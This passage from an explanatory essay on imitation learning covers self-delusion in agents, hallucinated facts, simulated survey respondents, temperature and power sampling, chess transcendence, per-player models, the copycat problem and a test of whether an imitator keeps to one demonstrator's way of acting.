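| Imitator that doesn't | 23% | 17% |

The deluded imitator repeats a failed drug exactly as often as the doctor does. The doctor is usually right to persist because of the examination, but the imitator has no evidence for doing so. Although it matches the recorded probability of each prescription given the history, in 41% of cases it does something that a doctor does once in 400.

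Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to treat the agent's own actions as interventions, which they write as do(a). If a is the action and o the outcome, the ordinary and corrected inferences are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

The corrected version drops P(a | θ), the evidence from the action itself, and keeps the evidence from its outcome. The paper illustrates this with a choice among five slot machines, one of which pays out more often than the rest. The expert knows which machine that is and uses it 60% of the time. An imitator that counted its own choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine in two of three sample runs. In three runs with the correction, the imitator tried several machines and ended up mostly on the best one. The results match what the formulas predict, though six runs are only an illustration.

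The correction doesn't suit every hidden variable. With the two critics, it would make the predictor ignore its own earlier sentences, so every new sentence would again be praise half the time. An illness exists before the prescription and doesn't depend on it, whereas the temperament of an imaginary author is whatever the text makes it. Ortega and colleagues make the related point that if the agent's action came first and determined which box held the prize, choosing a box really would be evidence about the prize. Applying the correction therefore requires a model of what causes what.

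It also requires training in which the agent acts, its action goes into the history, and an expert who can see the hidden facts then says what they would have done. The agent learns to predict the expert's choice in a history that its own guesses helped to create. DAgger collects advice in a similar way, but for a different reason. Its benefit shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, while self-delusion persists however much data there is.

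Recordings alone can't supply this training. If the agent prescribes A where the recorded doctor prescribed B, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. A different recording that begins with A doesn't show it either, because that patient probably had the other illness. Ortega and colleagues call learning from recordings in this setting an open problem. They expect little harm when the agent's observations reveal most of what the expert had access to, as they often do. For a chatbot, the correction would have to distinguish the chatbot's words from the user's.

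### Guessing facts in an expert's voice

A language model that invents a fact is in a similar position to the doctor's imitator. People who write "she was born on" in a biography usually know the date, and they seldom write that they don't. A model that has learned the style but not the date can assign each day a probability of about 1/365. The date it samples will sound as certain as a biographer's but be right only about once in 365 times.

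Next-word training does little to encourage a model to say "I don't know". Guessing uniformly among 365 dates gives an expected loss of ln 365, or 5.9 nats. If the model instead put half its probability on "I don't know", each date would become half as likely, and the loss on biographies that give the date would rise by ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual training objectives would lead a model to produce errors even if the training text contained none. When they asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, none gave the right title or year. Their analysis covers models that reason or search for documents, and it doesn't depend on next-word prediction or a particular type of network.

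*Innovation* (2026) explains that in an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, a statement is a fact if the source of the training documents can produce it, whether or not it is true. A model hallucinates if it gives any probability to other statements. By this definition, a model that matched the source perfectly would never hallucinate, but one trained on a finite sample has to infer what else the source might produce.

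An invented date then becomes part of the text. In human writing, a date in a biography is good evidence about the person, so a model that treats its own guess as the same kind of evidence may give an age or a star sign to match. Shkolnikov observed something similar with the secret options. After a model picked one at random, its explanations fit the pick, although no reason had come before it.

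Some confident errors occur instead because the training data is out of date. Shanahan and colleagues describe a model whose training ended before the 2022 football World Cup and which gives France as the current champion. A well-informed person would have said the same in 2018, so the model has imitated the people who wrote its training text correctly.

### Survey respondents whose answers don't fit together

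Researchers increasingly use language models to simulate survey respondents, which requires the model to keep to one author for each respondent. Suppose half the population answers yes to each of two questions, and each person gives the same answer to both. If a model answers each question in a separate conversation, it can match both averages and still produce all four combinations of answers equally often. Half of its simulated respondents then give a pair of answers that no real person gives, just as half the runs on the road with two trees changed sides. A company estimating how many people would say yes to both would get 25% instead of 50%.

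Answering all the questions in one conversation should help, since the model can then read its earlier answers, but the correlations between answers are often still wrong, and sometimes too strong. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reviews evidence that simulated samples vary too little and tend to caricature groups. Williams and colleagues (2026) found that neither describing a person to the model nor fine-tuning it reproduced the correlations in the World Values Survey, a large international study. Shi and Haupt (2026) found that simulated philosophers' views on different questions were more strongly correlated than real philosophers' views are, and that further training only partly corrected this. However, Ma and Powell (2025) found that models predict fairly well how pairs of attitudes correlate across a whole population.

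The model seems to settle on one type of person and give that type's standard answer to every question, rather than switching between types. This makes it too consistent, because real people hold some views that don't match their type. A perfect predictor would reproduce these exceptions in the right proportion even when it conditions on its own earlier answers, so that conditioning can't be the only cause of the excess consistency.

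Testing for such faults requires more than comparing averages. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) computes the correlation between answers to every pair of questions, such as those on the importance of family and respect for authority, and compares these correlations with those for real respondents. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) checks combinations of answers against the records of individual people.

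*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) adds a comparison with artificial respondents drawn from a Gaussian copula, a statistical formula fitted to real answers that reproduces each question's distribution and the correlations between questions. A language model that does no better on those measures adds nothing to what the human correlations already contain. According to the review, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) found that such a formula matched the best language-model respondents. The comparison puts the models at some disadvantage, because the formula needs real answers to the same questions, and researchers often use simulation when they have none.

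*Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) uses two fine-tuned models to try to get both the averages and the combinations of answers right. One predicts the distribution of answers to each question, and the other generates completed questionnaires. The method then adjusts how often it selects each questionnaire until the totals match the first model's predictions, without changing any individual answer. In a test on a commercial survey, the researchers used the simulated answers to set a price and a stock level, and this method earned the highest profit on held-out real answers. It still depends on the second model, because if the generated questionnaires show no link between two questions, selecting among them to match the averages generally won't create one.

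## Which changes make an imitator choose one way of acting and keep to it?

A cure for averaging may leave dithering untouched. The available changes differ mainly in how long a choice lasts, and each has a cost.

| Change | How long the choice lasts | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Majority action or low temperature | One action | Less common ways of acting |
| Action chunking | A short run of actions | Fast reactions |
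| Memory of past actions | As long as the demonstrators' own plans, if the policy learns them | Responsiveness, if the policy only repeats itself |
| Latent code | Usually one episode | The ability to change intention partway |
| Sharpening whole sequences | One episode | Variety, computing time and sometimes length |
| Label for a skill or goal | As long as the label stays the same | Independence from whoever or whatever supplies the label |
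| Label for a person | As long as the label stays the same | Data on each person, and some privacy |
| Reverse KL in control | The life of the policy | Every mode that training drops |
| Inspection of candidate policies | The life of the policy | A person's time, and any behavior not among the candidates |

Meeting halfway and asking for help work differently, because they change what the demonstrator does rather than how the imitator chooses.

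### Taking the most common action

The cheapest change needs no new training. A model that gives action a the probability p(a) can sample instead from

q(a) ∝ p(a)^(1/τ)

where τ is the temperature. At τ = 1, the model samples as it learned to. Lower temperatures favor common actions, and near zero the model always takes the most common one, the majority action. If 49% of drivers pass a tree on the left, 49% pass on the right and 2% go straight, a temperature of 0.5 reduces driving straight ahead from one run in 50 to about one in 1,200.

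Always taking the majority action doesn't make the car keep to a side. On the ring, where half the demonstrators go each way, a trained network will give clockwise a very slightly higher probability at some positions and counterclockwise at others. Taking the majority action turns each slight preference into a fixed rule. Unless every position favors the same direction, the agent soon reaches two neighboring positions that send it toward each other, and it moves back and forth between them forever instead of eventually reaching the far side, as the random walk did.

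Majority choice works better when the differences between demonstrators are mistakes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, use that word for a model that outperforms every demonstrator it learned from. They first prove that ordinary sampling can't achieve this if k demonstrators contribute equally to every situation. A perfect imitator then earns the average of their rewards,

R(imitator) = (1/k) Σ R(demonstrator i)

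and an average can't exceed its largest member. Lowering the temperature can. Suppose three chess players each blunder in a different third of positions and otherwise find the best move. Each player is right two thirds of the time, and so is a model that samples from their pooled moves. But in every position two of the three play the best move, so the majority action is always right. If all three blundered in the same positions, the majority action would be the blunder.

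Zhang and colleagues trained small language models only on lists of moves from games on the chess site Lichess. The training games for one model came from players rated up to 1000, for another up to 1300, and for a third up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models played at a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data, but the third did not surpass the players in its data.

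The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. The researchers used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate the 1000 model's chance of winning after each possible move. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0%, but in some positions the gain was more than 5 percentage points. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they blunder, and that they blunder in different places.

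Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model gained nothing because stronger players' moves vary less. In common positions, moves did become less varied as the rating limit rose. Another possible explanation is that a small network cannot play much above 1500 without a board, since the other two models also stopped near that rating.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, using invented facts and simulated writers so they could control who knew what. In one test, each of 100 writers knew 20% of the facts and made random errors about the rest. A model that gave its most likely answer was right more than 80% of the time, but when it sampled at ordinary temperature it was about as accurate as a single writer. The writers' errors were spread over many wrong answers, so the correct answer was usually the most common one, even though most writers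 were wrong.

Real people often share misconceptions, which a majority vote preserves. Abreu and colleagues show that a model can still surpass its sources if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are always right in their own fields and right half the time in the other's, so each averages 75% over both. If each writes 90% of the text in their own field, a model that simply samples is right 95% of the time (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5). The earlier proof doesn't apply because the lawyer and doctor no longer contribute equally to every question. Models can also answer questions by combining facts that no single writer knew, though less reliably. They answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut, and over 60% when they wrote out the intermediate step.

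In these experiments the model did something no demonstrator would do, such as playing a whole game at 1500 strength after learning only from players rated 1000 or less. This was a good result because the task had a correct answer. When demonstrators differ in taste or habit, the same procedure just removes the minority's behavior.

### When the most common action begins a rare plan

Greedy choice, which takes the most common action at each step, can miss the most common plan. Suppose 40% of demonstrators begin with action A and all continue in the same way, while the other 60% begin with B and split equally among three continuations. Each plan that begins with B then has a probability of 0.2. Greedy choice starts with B, so it ends up following a plan half as common as the one that begins with A.

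The alternative is to sharpen the distribution over whole plans by raising the probability of each complete sequence to a power α and rescaling. The table compares this with lowering the temperature at each step to 1/α.

| Method | Plan A | Each plan that starts with B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 40% | 20% |
| Each step at temperature 1/2 | 31% | 23% |
| Whole plans, α = 2 | 57% | 14% |
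| Each step at temperature 1/4 | 16% | 28% |
| Whole plans, α = 4 | 84% | 5% |

Lowering the temperature makes plan A rarer, even though it is the most likely plan. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, explain the general reason. Low-temperature sampling weights a first action by adding the probabilities of the plans that start with it, then raising the sum to the power α. Whole-plan sharpening raises each plan's probability to that power before adding, which favors an action with one likely continuation over an action with many unlikely ones. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) illustrates this with a model that can answer an arithmetic question by guessing or by planning. Low temperature makes it guess almost every time, while whole-sequence sharpening makes it plan.

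No model can list every possible text, so Karan and Du approximate the sharpened distribution. Their method repeatedly picks a random point in an answer, rewrites everything after it, and decides whether to keep the new version by comparing the two versions' probabilities. They report that this method, which requires no additional training, nearly matched reinforcement learning on mathematics and beat it on some other tasks.

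Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, dispute the explanation. They found that such samplers don't reach the sharpened distribution with realistic amounts of computing, and that a much simpler rule gives similar gains. The rule generates 16 answers in parallel and, after every 64 tokens, keeps and copies the four most likely. On 500 mathematics problems, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.0% with ordinary sampling, 63.1% at low temperature, 70.6% with one of the elaborate samplers and 70.0% with the simple rule.

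They then fine-tuned models to match the sharpened distribution closely. On the chat version of the same model, this worked better than any other method they tried, scoring 78.4% on the mathematics problems and 41.0% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 75.4% and 35.1% at low temperature. It did worse than the elaborate sampler on a weaker model, and it failed completely on the base version because the answers became far too short.

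Choosing the most likely answer favors short ones, because each added token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1. Suppose a model gives each token of a sensible 100-token answer a probability of 0.9, so that exact answer has a probability of about 0.00003. If the model stops without answering 1% of the time, the empty answer is nearly 400 times as likely as the sensible one, even though 99% of answers aren't empty. The most likely single answer can therefore be one that people hardly ever give.

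The same difficulty affects the choice between A and B. If the three continuations of B differ only trivially, such as in which lane a car uses on the same road, then B is one plan with 60% support and the greedy choice was right. Someone has to decide which sequences count as the same plan before "the most common plan" is a useful term.

### Telling the model whom it imitates

With a label, a policy can still produce the minority behavior that low temperature discards. If each driver on the road with two trees favors one side, a policy that receives the driver's name can steer left at both trees for one name and right at both for another. The policy needs no memory, because the name stays the same throughout the run.

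*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a set of networks that predict human chess moves, each trained for a different skill level. Each network was most accurate for players at its own level. But players of equal strength still differ, so separating them by skill leaves much of the mixture of playing styles.

McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, adapted Maia to 400 individual players. Ignoring the opening moves, the personal models predicted their player's moves correctly 4 to 5 percentage points more often than the best skill-level model. The gain depended on the amount of data:

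| Games by the player | Best skill-level model | Personal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

The personal models learned more than each player's strength. To identify an unknown member of the group from 100 games, the researchers ran all 400 models and chose the one that predicted the most moves. This worked 98% of the time, and slightly more often when they used only the player's serious mistakes. McIlroy-Young and colleagues point out that the same method could identify people who want to stay anonymous.

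Earlier methods needed 5,000 games to imitate an individual chess player, and fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that many. In *Learning to Imitate with Less*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) reduced the requirement to 20 games. They first trained one network on a varied set of players with long records, giving each player an embedding, a list of numbers that adjusts the network's predictions. For a new player, they copied the embedding of the most similar existing player and adjusted only those numbers. Prediction accuracy rose from 51.4% to 53.2%, about the same gain that earlier methods achieved with 5,000 games. They also used the approach to make language models imitate individual writers.

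Giving a policy a demonstrator's name doesn't guarantee that it will keep to one way of acting, because one person can have several. If a driver passes both trees on the left on some days and both on the right on others, a memoryless policy given that driver's name will still change sides on some runs. The chess networks could in principle have the same problem, since the one Tang and colleagues started from sees only the current position. But a chess position shows much of a player's plan, while a car's position in the middle of the lane shows little of the driver's.

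In driving, a label more often describes a maneuver than a person. In Triple-GAIL, a selector network chooses the maneuver. Fei and colleagues found a flaw in the basic form of this design that resembles the central problem of statistical matching. The discriminator ensures only that a weighted blend of the policy's and selector's outputs matches the demonstrations, so errors in the two could cancel out. The researchers added a loss that trains the selector directly on labeled demonstrations, and proved that each output must then match the demonstrations on its own.

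Like a latent code, a label can be wrong for the situation. A policy that commits to "move left" is dangerous if there is a truck on the left.

### Remembering past actions

A policy with memory can keep to one way of acting without a label. On the ring, remembering the last step is enough, but on the road with two trees the policy has to remember as far back as the first tree.

Past actions often predict the next one too well. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car waiting at a red light. The demonstrator brakes at every step until the light turns green, then accelerates at every step. A policy that repeats the demonstrator's previous action is wrong only once, when the light changes, so it is about 99% accurate on a recording of 100 steps. When the policy drives by itself, its previous action is always to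 brake, so the car never moves.

This is the copycat problem. The copycat ignores a light that it can see. A perfect predictor would use the light, so ignoring it is a learning error, but one that the training loss hardly penalizes. The doctor's imitator that repeated a failed drug had a different problem, because it lacked information that the doctor had.

Leaving past actions out of the input doesn't stop an imitator from copying them. Two successive camera images show whether a car was moving, and *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) reports that imitators commonly learn to recover past actions this way. It also lists several earlier studies in which policies given a history did worse than policies given only the present observation. Other researchers have called the problem "inertia" or "causal confusion". *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual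 Action Prediction* (2022) gives the example of a car that brakes late or not at all when it meets a pedestrian.

Wen and colleagues looked for copying in six simulated control tasks. They hid all velocities, so a policy had to compare two successive observations to infer speed. They trained a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. In every task, the imitator's actions were easier to predict than the demonstrator's. For a two-legged walker, the prediction error was less than a fifth of the demonstrator's, and one imitator fell over because its knee kept repeating the same movement. Some imitators of a running robot never started to move. Imitators also tended to earn the lowest rewards, relative to the demonstrator, in the tasks where their actions were most predictable.

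One remedy trains an opponent network alongside the policy. The opponent learns to predict the demonstrator's previous action from the demonstrator's next action and the policy's internal summary of the observations. The policy learns to prevent this while still predicting the next action. A further penalty limits how much information the summary can carry.

This allows commitment only if the opponent is given the next action. On the ring, a demonstrator's previous and next actions are always the same, so the opponent can infer the previous action from the next one, and discarding its direction wouldn't help the policy. At the traffic light, the two actions differ when the light changes. The policy must then discard the information that it was braking a moment ago, but it can still predict acceleration from the light. If the opponent weren't given the next action, it would push the policy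 on the ring to discard its direction, which would bring back the random walk.

The table shows the average reward in four of the tasks. DAgger could query the demonstrator 1,000 times, or 500,000 times for the humanoid.

| Task | One observation | Two observations | Two, with the remedy | DAgger | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,120 | 1,780 |
| Walker | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,170 | 2,428 |
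| Half-cheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,270 | 1,336 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 812 | 4,963 |

The remedy helped in all four, though only slightly on the humanoid, where every imitator did badly. Wen and colleagues also say it did not significantly improve policies that worked from images, as most policies for robots and cars would.

A test on the hopper suggests that researchers shouldn't judge imitators only by how well they predict recorded actions. Ordinary cloning from two observations predicted the demonstrator's actions in unseen recordings with about a tenth of the error of a version that used only the opponent network. But when the policies ran by themselves, ordinary cloning scored 293 and the other version scored 683.

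### When randomizing is right

Randomizing never beats the best single policy when the reward is fixed, but it can when an opponent adapts. Suppose a penalty kick scores 90% of the time if the goalkeeper dives the wrong way and 50% of the time if he dives the right way. A kicker who always aims left scores 50% of the time once goalkeepers know it, while one who picks a side at random scores 70% of the time whichever way the goalkeeper dives.

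Suppose an imitator learns from kickers who aim left 55% of the time. If it samples from their frequencies, it scores at least 68% of the time, compared with 50% if it always takes the majority action and the goalkeeper has noticed. Committing to one side for a whole match would also be a mistake, because the first kick would reveal the rest. The imitator should sample afresh for each kick, which is the same behavior that ruined the walk on the ring. McIlroy-Young and colleagues mention a related danger in chess, where someone could train against a model of a particular player to beat that player.

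Variety can also be the goal, as when a model proposes candidate molecules or attempts a proof. When Talwar and colleagues gave a model several attempts at each mathematics problem, strong sharpening reduced the number of problems it solved, but mild sharpening (α = 1.5) increased that number if the model had many attempts. Mild sharpening brought out methods that the model otherwise seldom used.

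An imitator should also randomize if its demonstrators do. The generous critic complains in one sentence out of ten, so it writes ten sentences without a complaint only 35% of the time. At a temperature near zero, an imitator that starts with praise will never complain.

In all these cases, the imitator should choose again as often as the demonstrator does. A kicker chooses at every kick, a driver with a daily habit once a day, and a person with a fixed style hardly ever. The pooled frequencies can be the same for all three, so we can't tell from them how often the demonstrator chooses.

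### A test against individual demonstrators

Comparing an imitator's whole runs with those of individual demonstrators can show whether it keeps to one way of acting. This comparison needs recordings that identify the demonstrator, or at least keep each run separate so that researchers can group similar runs.

1. Let the imitator act by itself from start to finish. A copycat looks excellent on recorded situations.
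2. Set aside some complete runs by each demonstrator and use the rest to build a model of that person. If there is too little data for a model, record a few features of whole runs, such as the side chosen at each tree or the number of reversals.
3. Give each of the imitator's runs τ the score S(τ) = maxᵢ ln pᵢ(τ), where pᵢ(τ) is the probability of the run's actions under demonstrator i. This finds the one person who explains the whole run best. Compare runs of similar length, since longer runs have lower probabilities.
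4. Score the runs that were set aside in the same way, and find the level that only 5% of them fall below.
5. Count how many of the imitator's runs fall below that level. If the share is far above 5%, the imitator is producing runs that none of these people would.

The two critics show why step 3 uses individuals. A ten-sentence review with nine sentences of praise and one complaint scores −3.3 under the generous critic. A review with five of each scores −12.0 under either critic, so it stands out. Under the pooled average, in which praise and complaints are equally common, both reviews score −6.9.

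The test needs to be checked on false runs, which one can make by joining the beginning of one person's run to the end of another's at a point where their situations match. Like a dithering policy's runs, these contain only human actions in familiar states. If they pass the test, its models or features are too crude to detect dithering.

A simpler version divides each run in two, identifies the most likely demonstrator from each half and counts how often the answers agree. With the two trees, the halves always agree for real drivers but only half the time for the memoryless policy. This works when the modes are distinct, but personal style takes longer to recognize. McIlroy-Young and colleagues' models identified a player from 10 complete games 86% of the time, but only 11% of the time without the first 30 moves (counting both sides), so half a game would provide very little evidence of who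 was playing.

Existing measures of style don't do all of this. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, adapted a chess network to 16 leading players and compared the distribution of its moves with each player's. They first checked their measure on the players, as step 4 recommends. Two sets of games by the same player differed by at most 0.069, and sets by different players by at least 0.101. The general network differed from its targets by 0.159 on average, and the adapted network by 0.141. Adding a search through possible continuations reduced the average difference to 0.101, but it also reduced how often the network predicted the player's exact move, from 45.5% to 26.3%.

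The best imitator's distance from its target is 0.101, about the same as the distance between the two most similar players. Sogliuzzo and colleagues also caution that the search may have blurred the distribution rather than captured the style. Because they took single moves from positions in human games, a model that changed its plan every few moves could still score well.

A policy that always goes left around the tree will also pass the test, because some driver always does. Finding lost modes requires counting how many runs resemble each demonstrator and comparing those shares with the population's. A lopsided result would spoil a traffic simulation, but a passenger in a single car needs only one safe way around the tree.
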